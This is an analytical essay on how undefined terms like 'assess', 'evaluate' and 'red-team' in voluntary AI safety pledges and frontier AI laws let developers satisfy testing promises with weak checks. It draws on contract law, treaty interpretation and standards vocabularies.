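# How Undefined Words for Testing and Evaluation Let AI Safety Commitments Go Unmet

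## What an evaluation promise contains and what it leaves open

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, check those models for dangerous abilities. They check, for instance, whether a model can break into a computer network on its own or help a novice make a biological weapon. Since 2023 these companies have promised governments and the public that they will run such checks, and since 2025 some laws have required them. Depending on the document, a company must "test" a model, "evaluate" it, "assess" its risks, "red-team" it or submit to an "audit". An *evaluation duty* is any such promise or legal requirement.

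Many of these duties leave their central verb undefined, so a developer may do far less than readers expected and still have kept the promise, at least on paper. Developers can also break a promise whose meaning is clear. Telling these cases apart requires checking who promised what, in which words, and what the company then did.

### The documents, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). For major new releases, they promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", meaning deliberate attacks on their own products to find flaws. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The list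 names no enforcer or penalty, and the White House called it "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

That November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) affirms that developers of unusually powerful systems have a strong responsibility for safety, "through systems for safety testing, through evaluations, and by other appropriate measures". The declaration is a political statement about what companies ought to do, and nobody can enforce it. A smaller group of governments and companies also agreed there to collaborate on testing new models (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023).

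The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are also voluntary. Sixteen companies signed at the start, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted twenty. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

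Each Seoul signatory also promised to publish a *safety framework*, a policy that names dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards they trigger. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies typically include capability thresholds, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and conditions for halting a release. On its own, a framework binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it.

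*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the European market, to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The duty has applied since August 2025. One way to comply is through a Code of Practice drafted by thirteen independent experts. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (European Commission, 2025) explains that signing is voluntary. The Commission said it would focus on whether companies that sign keep to the Code (European Commission, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a company up to 3% of its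 global turnover. However, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission, 2026) describes technical talks with the company as the Commission's "first tool of choice".

Three American states have passed very similar laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

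Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the March 2026 amendments, which brought the act into line with California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines sixteen terms, including "property" and "person", but not "assess" or "evaluate", although a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

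The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day as New York's. From 2028 it also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which California and New York do not, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In New York and Illinois, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under either law.

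### Five words for checking a model

A *test* is a procedure that someone runs on a model to get a result. For example, an engineer might ask a model 300 questions about laboratory virus work and count the right answers. *Evaluation* is a broader term that covers tests and also looser ways of judging a model's abilities, behaviour or risks, such as asking a biologist to read the answers and say how useful they would be to a criminal.

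A *risk assessment* is a judgement about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It may rest on tests, but an analyst could instead reason from published research, experience with last year's model and the safeguards that the company plans to add. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) distinguishes risk assessment, "a multi-step process", from model evaluations, a range of methods that serve it. In an October 2023 paper on safety practices, the UK government similarly wrote that evaluations and red-teaming "can help assess the risks" of a model.

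*Red-teaming* means trying to make a model behave harmfully, in order to find its flaws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) describes it as testing by "adversarial processes and techniques" meant to exploit a system's deficiencies. The tester's intent matters, so someone who reads out a fixed list of questions and notes the answers is testing the model but not really attacking it.

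An *audit* is a check of a company's models or conduct against stated criteria, normally by someone independent of the company. According to Morrison Foerster, the Illinois auditor examines whether the developer complied with the framework requirements and how good its internal controls are. In principle, an auditor might do much of that from the company's records, without querying a model.

Official documents sometimes depart from these everyday meanings, but the meanings still show why the choice of word matters. A company that has promised a risk assessment can keep that promise by writing a memo, while a promise of external red-teaming requires it to let outsiders attack its product.

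### The elements of an evaluation duty

The verb is only one of the things an evaluation duty must specify. The duty must also make clear who does the checking, what activity they carry out, on which model, when, and how thoroughly. It must then set out what follows, such as a published report, a new safeguard or a delayed release. Each of these is an *element* of the duty. A document that specified all of them might require a team with no financial tie to the developer to run a named set of hacking and bioweapons tests on the release version of every new model, and to finish two weeks before customers get access. The developer would have to publish the scores, and delay the release if they passed a stated mark.

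Real documents tend to be precise about some elements and vague about others. The 2023 White House list is fairly exact about which models it covers. For the first seven companies, promises about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful" than anything then on the market, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, so a new model that only equalled GPT-4 was not covered. For the eight companies that joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* uses the company's own best existing model as the point of comparison. The two groups therefore made nearly the same red-teaming promise about different sets of models, and neither list sets a minimum number of hours or attackers.

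Illinois has strict rules on auditor independence and reporting. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, the fee cannot depend on the result, and a public summary is due within 30 days. But the auditor checks the company against the requirements of a framework that the company itself writes. Article 55 of the EU Act sets a standard for the evaluation itself, "the state of the art", but its content changes every year and readers have to look it up elsewhere.

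### Commitment I, and two ways of keeping it

In Commitment I, under "Outcome 1" of the Seoul text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies undertake to "assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems" throughout the "AI lifecycle". This includes assessing them "before deploying that model or system" and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The assessments "should consider model capabilities", the context in which companies develop and deploy the model, and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate".

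| Element | What Commitment I fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company must make the assessment | Whether any outsider takes part |
| Activity | A risk assessment covering capabilities, context and safeguards | Whether anyone runs a test, and of what kind |
| Which model | "Frontier" models or systems, with a definition | Whether an early version can stand in for the finished one |
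| When | At some point before deployment | How long before; whether to assess during training at all; what counts as deploying |
| Standard | Nothing | How long, how hard and how skilled the check must be |
| What follows | Nothing here; later commitments deal with thresholds and transparency | What the company must write down about the assessment |

The phrase "as appropriate" leaves a decision to the party that made the promise. It appears twice in Commitment I, at the two points where the text might otherwise have required a check during training or a review of outsiders' findings. The closing definitions explain "frontier AI" and "home governments" and comment on thresholds, but they do not define "assess", "evaluation" or "deploy". The wording about training was open enough that Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote a paper about it, *What information should be shared with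 whom "before and during training"?* (2025).

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in the UK government's press release that the companies were "all agreeing to the same commitments on AI safety". They did all agree to the same wording. Two invented signatories, Alder and Birch, can serve as an example.

Alder finishes its new model and hands it to an outside team for six weeks. The team gets the version that customers will use, plus a copy without the safeguards, and tries to get the model to help with weapons and hacking. The team then writes a report. Alder's managers read it, fix two problems and release the model.

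Birch saves a copy of its model halfway through training. One of its engineers spends a day asking this copy multiple-choice questions about biology and computer security, and the scores are low. A colleague adds a page on who will use the model and which filters Birch intends to build, and concludes that the risk is acceptable. Birch trains the model for another three months, then releases it without repeating either step.

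Both companies publish the same statement, that they assessed the risks of their model before deployment, taking account of its capabilities, its context of use and their safeguards. Alder's claim is plainly true, but Birch's is harder to fault than it should be. The promise was to assess risks, and Birch wrote an assessment before release that considered all three subjects. Birch used no outside evaluators, but companies have to consider outside results only "as appropriate", and in Commitment VIII they agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. Birch can even claim to have done something Alder did not, since it looked at its model during training.

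The two checks differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. A model can gain abilities in the second half of its training, so low scores at the midpoint prove little about the finished product. A day of multiple-choice questions also can't show what a persistent user might get out of the model over a month. Readers can't tell from the sentence both companies published when the testing took place, how long it lasted or what method it used.

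A company could arguably do less than Birch and still meet Commitment I. Suppose a developer ran no tests and reasoned from published research and its experience with an earlier model. It would still have assessed the risks. Commitment I mentions evaluation results only as something an assessment should consider where appropriate, and this developer could reply that it had none to consider.

### Four verdicts on a doubtful case

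Critics could raise several complaints against Birch, and they do not all deserve the same answer.

One complaint is that a day is too short. Most people who work on testing would probably agree, but Commitment I sets no minimum, so the text doesn't support the complaint. This is a *latitude case*, in which a weaker practice falls within the wording because the drafters left a term open. The complaint that Birch should have tested the model and not just quizzed it is also a latitude case.

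The complaint about the early version is stronger because the critic can cite the promise's wording. Birch had to assess the risks before deploying "that model", and the critic will argue that a half-trained copy is a different model. Birch will answer that it is one model at two stages, and that a promise covering the whole "AI lifecycle" must allow for early checks. When the parties disagree about what the wording requires and nobody has ruled, the case is a *disputed reading*. Disputes over the Seoul commitments are likely to remain disputed readings, since no court or regulator is assigned to settle them under the document.

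A *clear breach* is conduct that fails the wording on any reasonable reading. If Birch had released the model in March and first assessed its risks in April, it would have been in clear breach whatever "assess" means. Birch may be close to a clear breach elsewhere in the document. In the preamble, the signatories affirm that they will implement current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe threats, but Birch gave no outsider access to the model. Its best defence under Commitment I, that outside involvement is optional, helps little under the preamble. A verdict therefore applies to particular conduct under a particular clause, and the same company can receive several at once.

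All this assumes that the critic knows what Birch did. Usually a critic would have only the published sentence, which could describe either six weeks of outside work or one day of questions. An *unverifiable case* is one where outsiders lack the facts to tell whether a company met the wording. The Seoul text allows for some of these cases, since companies promise public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. Binding law does not automatically make compliance verifiable. The law firm Akerman wrote in 2026, shortly before Illinois enacted its audit requirement, that neither California nor New York yet had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

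Even a secure latitude verdict shows only that the wording allowed the weak practice, not that better wording would have prevented it. If the Seoul drafters had written "six weeks of testing by an outside team on the finished model", Birch might have hired the team, or it might have refused to sign. It might also have signed and run its one-day check anyway, knowing that nobody could fine it. The same conduct would then have been a clear breach, with no gain in safety. The loose wording did harm only if Birch would have signed the stricter text and kept to it. Alder signed the loose text and tested for six weeks anyway, so the wording alone cannot explain the difference between the two companies.

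Other causes can produce the same shortfall. Some checks are superficial because a company is short of time or money before a launch. Others are superficial because nobody knows how to do better; the 2023 White House list described model evaluations as "an open area of scientific inquiry". These causes are hard to separate by comparing documents, because the documents differ in several ways at once. If companies test more thoroughly under the EU Act than under the Seoul commitments, the reason might be the Code's fuller wording or the 3% fine. Better evidence would come from a case where a definition changed but the penalties did not, or from internal records showing that a company chose the cheaper check because the text allowed it.

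## Why drafters leave terms undefined and how such terms are read

Lawyers debated undefined terms long before anyone promised to evaluate an AI model. They recognize several good reasons for leaving terms undefined and a few bad ones, and courts have rules for interpreting such terms. Most of the reasons, and nearly all of the rules, are based on the assumption that someone will eventually decide what the terms mean.

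### Four kinds of open wording

A word is *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct meanings. In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S.*, a standard case in American contract courses, a Swiss company ordered chicken from a New York exporter and received stewing hens. The buyer argued that "chicken" meant a young bird fit for frying or roasting, and the exporter argued that it meant any chicken. Either meaning could be used to classify every bird in the shipment, so the dispute was only over which one applied. A federal judge ruled for the exporter in 1960 because the buyer had failed to prove the narrower meaning.

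Sentence structure can cause the same trouble even when every word is clear. In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted a Maine law that exempted a list of food-industry activities from overtime pay. The list ended with "packing for shipment or distribution". The dairy's delivery drivers distributed food but did not pack it. They had no right to overtime if "distribution" was a separate item on the list, but they did if the phrase meant packing for either purpose. A comma after "shipment" would have helped the dairy, but its absence proved little because Maine's drafting manual discouraged that comma, as Weaver (2017) noted in *First Circuit Cites Volume 126 Note on State Legislative Drafting*. Bloomberg Law reported that linguistic conventions, the exemption's purpose and its legislative history all failed to resolve the question. The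 court sided with the drivers because the overtime law exists to protect workers. Maine's legislature later redrafted the list with semicolons. The phrase "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's safety framework led to a similar dispute over its GPT-5.3-Codex model.

A *vague* word has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Contracts for buying companies usually let the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale closes. The phrase is roughly clear, but it doesn't specify how bad the change must be. In 2008 the chemical firm Hexion tried to withdraw from its $10.6 billion purchase of a rival, Huntsman. The two sides could not agree which measure of earnings to use, or whether to compare quarters or years, according to Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*. Delaware's courts require a change that is "durationally significant", which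 narrows such disputes but does not end them.

In everyday speech, people also call a statement vague when it merely lacks detail. In *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, the philosopher Scott Soames (2010) recalls a benefits officer who asked whether his children were young enough for an insurance policy. Soames answered that both were over 21. The officer called this too vague, because cover could run until a child's 26th birthday. "Over 21" has a sharp boundary, but it didn't tell the officer whether the children were under 26. The sentence that Alder and Birch both published lacks detail in much the same way. Its readers need to know what each company did more than they need a sharper definition of "assess".

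A *deferral clause* leaves the decision to the party that made the promise. The GATT, the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in wartime or a similar emergency. Read literally, those words let a country decide for itself whether it is excused. In 2019, however, a World Trade Organization panel ruling on Ukraine's complaint against Russia held that the panel could check for itself whether such an emergency existed, and that a country must invoke the clause in good faith. "As appropriate" in the Seoul commitments is also a deferral clause, but no panel exists to review its use.

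Commitment I contains most of these faults. Birch and its critic quarrelled over "that model" because the phrase was ambiguous, and the complaint that a day was too short depended on the vagueness of "assess". Words such as "acceptable" raise another difficulty, because two people can know all the facts about a risk and still disagree about whether anyone should accept it. Waldron (1994), in *Vagueness in law and language*, calls such words *contestable*, since people use them to argue for rival standards.

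### Open texture

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that every general rule is to some degree open about which cases it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* credits him with a concerted effort in the 1950s and 1960s to use the philosophy of language to explain law. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle or a toy car with an electric motor, and its author may never have thought about either.

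In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature *open texture* and traced it to two handicaps. Lawmakers cannot foresee every situation that will arise, and so they have not decided what they want in the situations they fail to foresee. Anyone who tried to define "evaluation" in 2023 would have faced both handicaps. The drafter might have pictured a person typing questions into a chatbot, but a lasting definition would have had to anticipate models that operate a computer for hours on their own and settle how much of that activity a test should cover.

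### Agreement and advantage

Drafters often leave a word open when they could have closed it, partly so that negotiators who disagree can still sign the same sentence. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, an influential article on why countries depart from treaties, describe negotiators who foresee a problem, fail to solve it and settle on wording that each side can read in its own way. Choi and Triantis report a similar explanation for vague takeover contracts. Raising a hard question might end the deal, and some advisers, such as investment bankers, earn their fee only if the parties sign. Choi and Triantis also cite Colin Diver, a scholar of administrative law, who argued in 1983 that clearer rules are usually harder to agree on because they make conflicts of value more obvious.

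Negotiators can also soften the verb. The political scientist Beth Simmons notes that hard law uses "must" and soft law uses "should", and cites Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's argument that countries prefer soft law when negotiation is difficult. Commitment I uses "should" when it lists what an assessment "should consider".

A vague term can also favour one side. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, gives lawyers a short series of questions. The first is whether the vague term would bring "a material strategic advantage". If so, Thomas recommends using it without considering the remaining questions. The second is whether precise wording would reveal confidential information or send a bad signal, in which case Thomas again recommends the vague term. Thomas asks only later whether the provision is central to the deal, which counts in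 favour of precision.

A party may avoid spelling out when a deal can collapse because doing so can make it look as though it expects a collapse or likes to sue. Choi and Triantis doubt that this fully explains the vagueness, since the same parties readily negotiate the exact fee for walking away. They are also sceptical of a popular theory that both sides stay vague to gain leverage in later bargaining, because any leverage one side gains comes at the other's expense.

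An AI company might have similar motives. If it promised to run a named set of tests, it would reveal to competitors what it fears in its own models and give critics something to check. But undefined terms can't prove that a signatory reasoned this way, because a drafter with honest doubts about the science would have chosen the same words.

### What a definition costs

Legal scholars call a precise provision a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and an open one a *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that the two differ mainly in when someone decides what they require. Lawmakers decide this for a rule before people act, while a court or agency decides it for a standard afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. A rule takes more work to write and a standard takes more work to apply, so the choice depends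 heavily on how often the situation it covers will arise.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that defining "evaluation" costs a government 100 once, including experts' time and months of negotiation. Each dispute costs 8 to resolve if the word is undefined and 3 if it is defined, so the definition saves 5 per dispute and recovers its cost after 20 disputes. Over 50 disputes, the total cost is 250 with the definition and 400 without it. Over six disputes, the totals are 118 and 48, so the government would have done better to leave the word undefined.

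Besides the cost of disputes, an undefined word makes people pay to find out what the law requires of them before they act. If sixteen companies each release four models and spend 2 per release on advice about the word, they spend 128 before anyone complains. A definition that made the advice unnecessary would then pay for itself even if no dispute arose.

Under a voluntary pledge, however, nobody resolves disputes, so an undefined word costs its drafters nothing, while defining it still costs 100. A company that cannot lose a case also has little reason to buy advice. This calculation wrongly implies that nobody should ever define a term in a pledge, because it leaves out the public, who took no part in the drafting and may get weaker checks than they expected. Courts can gradually clarify an open standard in a law as they decide cases, and later readers can rely on those decisions, but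 a pledge produces no such decisions.

Choi and Triantis make a bolder argument for vague terms, that the expense of going to court is itself useful. Precise measures are cheap to check but often wrong. A contract could let a buyer withdraw if the target's share price fell by 20%, but that price could fall just because the whole market did. Some contracts still use numbers. The 2007 agreement to buy Goodman Global for $2.65 billion required the company to have earned at least $255 million. Under a vague clause, a seller who wants to hold the buyer to the deal must pay to sue.

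Suppose, again with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to the seller, that the case costs 30, and that the court gets the answer right four times in five. A seller whose business is still sound can expect 80 from the court, or 50 after costs, and will sue. A seller whose business has collapsed can expect only 20, a loss of 10 after costs, and will give up. The cost of suing therefore separates good claims from bad ones, which the share price could not do reliably. If the case cost only 10, both sellers would sue, and at 90 neither would.

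Choi and Triantis's models also depend on the ratio of litigation costs to the amount at stake, and on a court whose judgments correlate at least roughly with the truth. Scott and Triantis had already suggested in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2005) that parties could make vague terms more useful by agreeing in advance on who must prove what. The Seoul commitments provide neither such a court nor such an agreement.

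### When open wording works better

A precise rule can be the worse choice even when a court is available and there is money to spare. Diver's main example was an American rule that barred pilots from flying commercial planes once they turned 60. Anyone could apply it, but it grounded healthy pilots of 61 and let some sick pilots of 58 keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk" would fit the purpose better, though two examiners might apply it differently. A long medical formula might be exact and fit the purpose, but few pilots could work out whether it allowed them to fly. Diver called these qualities *transparency* (clear words), *congruence* (fit with the purpose) and *accessibility* (ease of use), and a drafter who improves one often damages another.

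Detail also creates loopholes. Chayes and Chayes give the US tax code as an example and cite the maxim that to express one thing is to exclude another. If a regulation lists eight required tests, a company can fairly conclude that a ninth is optional. The United States nevertheless moved towards detail in its arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 filled two or three pages, while the later START treaty on strategic weapons was the size of a telephone book. Chayes and Chayes think a broad standard can work better than detailed regulations if there is "some confidence" in the people who will apply it.

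New technology makes this argument stronger. For *Convergent Flexibility* (2026), Canfil ran a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes for 450 advanced law students and lawyers. Each advised on whether a new satellite fell under the limits in an imaginary treaty. Some read a treaty with specific terms, and others read one with more general terms. The satellite was either ordinary or had an unfamiliar kind of orbit. Readers of the specific treaty generally applied it to the ordinary satellite but not to the unfamiliar one, an effect of almost five points on a seven-point scale. Readers of the general treaty tended to restrict both satellites.

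Canfil also told some participants that their client was a government eager to launch the satellite, and others that it was a neutral registry. The two groups reached much the same conclusions, but those advising the government more often warned that a permissive reading would damage its credibility. This suggests that lawyers don't always find the reading their client wants, although the participants knew that judges would mark their work for persuasiveness.

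Canfil also compares two real treaties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, at under 350 words, bans the use in war of poisonous "or other gases". Four decades later, other countries read it as covering the new tear gases that American forces used in Vietnam, and the United States eventually stopped using them against enemy combatants. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lists substances by chemical structure, and after a 2018 attack in Britain its members took about two years to add the Soviet-designed nerve agent novichok. Canfil treats this delay as a failure of specific wording, but the contrast is probably too neat, because the convention also has a general definition of chemical weapons that covers toxic chemicals outside its lists.

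Canfil's results support *general* words, which need not be vague. "Vehicle" is broader than "horse-drawn carriage" but no vaguer. An 1885 ban on vehicles would have covered the motor car that appeared a year later, while a ban on horse-drawn carriages would not. But although breadth makes a ban stricter, it makes a duty to do something easier to meet, since someone ordered to bring a vehicle can bring a bicycle.

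"Assess" is a broad verb in this way, which allows Birch's one-day check to count. A broad word for the models covered has the opposite effect, because it extends the duty to products that nobody had imagined. A drafter who wants an evaluation duty to last might therefore define the covered models broadly and specify narrowly what the developer must do to evaluate them. The narrow part will go out of date, which is one reason that under some proposals AI rules would start as principles and become specific later.

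### How companies supply the missing meaning

Companies bound by an undefined term have to act on some reading of it before any court has ruled. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers did so after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, in a summary of Edelman's 1992 article, explains that the act outlawed discrimination but did not clearly define it, so employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules.

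These structures were a form of *symbolic compliance*. They showed outsiders that an employer was paying attention to the law, whether or not they changed who got hired. In a summary of a later research project, on the grants database Grantome, Edelman acknowledged that earlier research gave few clues about whether such structures influenced employees to assert their legal rights. So an equal-opportunity office can be a symbol and also do good work. In later writing, Edelman argued that courts had begun to treat the existence of these offices as evidence of compliance, which made the employers' reading part of the law.

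An AI company's safety framework and its *system cards*, the reports that developers publish with their models, could work similarly. They might record serious testing or mainly reassure readers. If enough companies publish the same kind of document, a regulator who later has to decide what "assess" means may just look at what the industry already does.

Precise wording can also be exploited, through what Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, two scholars of law and business, called *creative compliance* in 1991. A company obeys the letter of a rule in order to defeat its purpose. British companies, for example, could keep debts out of their group accounts by placing them in a firm that they controlled in practice but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. Chayes and Chayes describe a similar case in trade. The GATT prohibits import quotas, so when American steelmakers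 demanded protection, lawyers in the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". People disagree about how to judge such conduct. Cornut St-Pierre, in *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers*, writes that some observers equate tax avoidance with ordinary planning while others lump it together with fraud.

A better definition can therefore turn symbolic compliance into creative compliance. If the Seoul text had demanded forty hours of red-teaming, a reluctant company could have met the requirement with forty hours of bad red-teaming, though critics could at least have counted the hours.

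Chayes and Chayes argue that countries seldom violate treaties on purpose, and that ambiguous language, limited capacity and slow social change explain much of what looks like violation. They acknowledge that nobody can verify empirically how far countries comply with their agreements in general. They assume a tendency to comply because they find it useful for studying how to improve compliance. Ambiguity also cannot explain every failure. Countries missed targets under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, although its language was clear and nobody disputed what it required.

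One of Chayes and Chayes's own examples does not fit the innocent explanation well. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required certain radars to stand "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably still the periphery. The United States did not react, and some observers thought its silence encouraged the Soviet Union to build the next radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes single out Krasnoyarsk as the one alleged Soviet violation that was not open to argument. The failure to challenge a disputed reading of a vague phrase may therefore have led to a clear breach of it.

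### How a court would read the Seoul text

If a court did have to interpret Commitment I, it would normally begin with the *ordinary meaning* of "assess", unless the context showed that the writers were using a *technical term*. The buyer in the chicken case tried to prove such a usage in the poultry trade and failed. In ordinary English, to assess something is to form a judgement about it, which favours Birch. A critic would have to show that people who work on AI safety had a settled, narrower usage and that the signatories knew it.

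Courts also presume that different words in the same document have different meanings. Birch's lawyer would point out that Commitment I uses both "assess" and "evaluations" but requires the developer only to assess. The same presumption would hurt a developer under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, where evaluation and assessment are separate duties, so a written risk assessment could not easily satisfy both.

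If a contract remains unclear, a court may choose the reading that is less favorable to the party that wrote it. Policyholders often invoke this rule against insurers. It would do little for critics of the Seoul text, since no single signatory wrote it. It would matter more for a safety framework, which a company drafts alone, if a court ever treated the framework as something like a contract.

American judges sometimes also ask what each side knew about how the other understood the contract. In 2007 the private-equity firm Cerberus wanted to abandon its purchase of United Rentals by paying a $100 million fee, and the contract was ambiguous about whether it could. Choi and Triantis recount that the court ruled for Cerberus's side because United Rentals knew, or should have known, that the buyer thought the fee was its only obligation. By the same reasoning, a government that knew a company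 meant only a desk study by "assess", and said nothing, would have weak grounds to complain later.

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets rules for interpreting treaties, but it does not cover the Seoul signatories' promises. The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, and the Seoul signatories are companies. Under Article 31, a reader must interpret a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. The reader also takes account of how the parties have since applied the treaty, and gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one. If Article 31 did apply, purpose would be the critic's best argument against Birch, since a day of multiple-choice questions on an unfinished model can hardly be the purpose of a document about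 the safety of frontier AI.

People can borrow these rules to argue about a pledge. A journalist can reasonably appeal to its purpose, and a company's lawyer can reasonably appeal to the contrast between "assess" and "evaluations", but neither has the authority to settle the matter. Chayes and Chayes note that international law also often lacks a compulsory judge, and they think public argument between the parties can still clarify what a rule means. That seems most likely to work where the parties watch each other closely and have a lot to lose, as the Cold War powers did. Under a binding law such as the EU's AI Act, a court can settle the dispute.

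## What counts as testing, evaluation, assessment or red-teaming

Birch's critic needs a settled technical meaning for "assess", but would find little about the word in official definitions. Standards bodies have defined "testing" and "audit" with some care, and an American executive order defined "red-teaming". Some of the stricter definitions would help Birch rather than the critic.

### Two official vocabularies

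The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for people who check whether products, services or organisations meet requirements. It defines testing as the "determination of one or more characteristics" of an object according to a procedure, which can be any specified way of doing something. An auditor gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements set in advance.

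The vocabulary has no separate main entries for "evaluation" and "assessment". According to its introduction, it omits general terms whose everyday meaning is good enough. A note adds that in accreditation, where one body formally approves another's competence to do checks, the audit is called an "assessment". Someone trained in this vocabulary could therefore read "assess" as the ordinary verb or as a formal audit, and Birch would naturally choose the ordinary verb.

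For AI, the US government's standards agency, NIST, goes further in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), which makes evaluation the umbrella term. Evaluating a system means determining, with or without numbers, how far it meets a set of criteria, using a "defined, clear and documented methodology". Testing is a strict method of evaluation, because the tester must measure something by a specified and repeatable procedure. The document's examples of tests include scoring a system on how many inputs from a fixed dataset it answers in the expected way. Its examples of evaluations include an organisation comparing software vendors, which it could presumably do from the vendors' written material without testing their software.

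The outline also covers verification and validation. In NIST's usage, engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it suits its intended use. A chatbot's filter might pass verification by blocking every request on the developer's list, yet fail validation because it doesn't stop real misuse. ISO/IEC instead uses verification to mean confirming that a claim about the past is true, such as "we asked the model 300 questions", and validation to mean confirming that a claim about future use is plausible. A law that told a developer to "verify its evaluation results" could therefore mean confirming either that the reported scores are genuine or that the model meets its specification.

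### Red-teaming with and without attacks

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under the order, dedicated teams using adversarial methods do this work "most often", so testing without adversarial methods could also count as red-teaming. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this was broader than the usual meaning in computer security, where a red team imitates an attacker. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so the definition no longer has official force.

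Neither of the main voluntary texts defines any of these words. The 2023 White House list calls for red-teaming, "safety evaluations" and "adversarial testing" without explaining how they differ, though it treats red-teaming as one kind of evaluation. In the Seoul text that AGORA reproduces, the signatories cite "the evolving state of the science" and reserve the right to change their approach, provided they explain the change publicly.

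| Word | ISO/IEC | NIST outline | White House order | A weak check that might qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic by a specified procedure | Measuring a characteristic by a strict, repeatable procedure | No definition | A short quiz with fixed questions |
| Evaluation | No entry of its own | Judging a target against criteria by a documented method | No definition | A documented review of published research |
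| Assessment | No entry of its own; another name for some audits | Not in its table of terms | No definition | A memo |
| Audit | Judging objectively whether an object fulfils set requirements | Not in its table of terms | No definition | A review of records against the company's own rules |
| Red-teaming | No entry | Not in its table of terms; notes inconsistent use | Structured testing to find flaws, usually by adversarial methods | A fixed list of harmful requests |

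### Where one check can replace another

Birch's day of multiple-choice questions was a test by both standards, because its engineer followed a fixed procedure and got a number, and anyone with access to the model could repeat it. Alder's outside team spent six weeks trying to get harmful help from its model. If the attackers improvised, they may not have run a "test" in NIST's sense, because nobody could repeat what they did step by step. Their work would still be an evaluation if they documented their method. A drafter who changed "evaluate" to "test" to toughen a promise could therefore let Birch pass and make Alder's better work optional.

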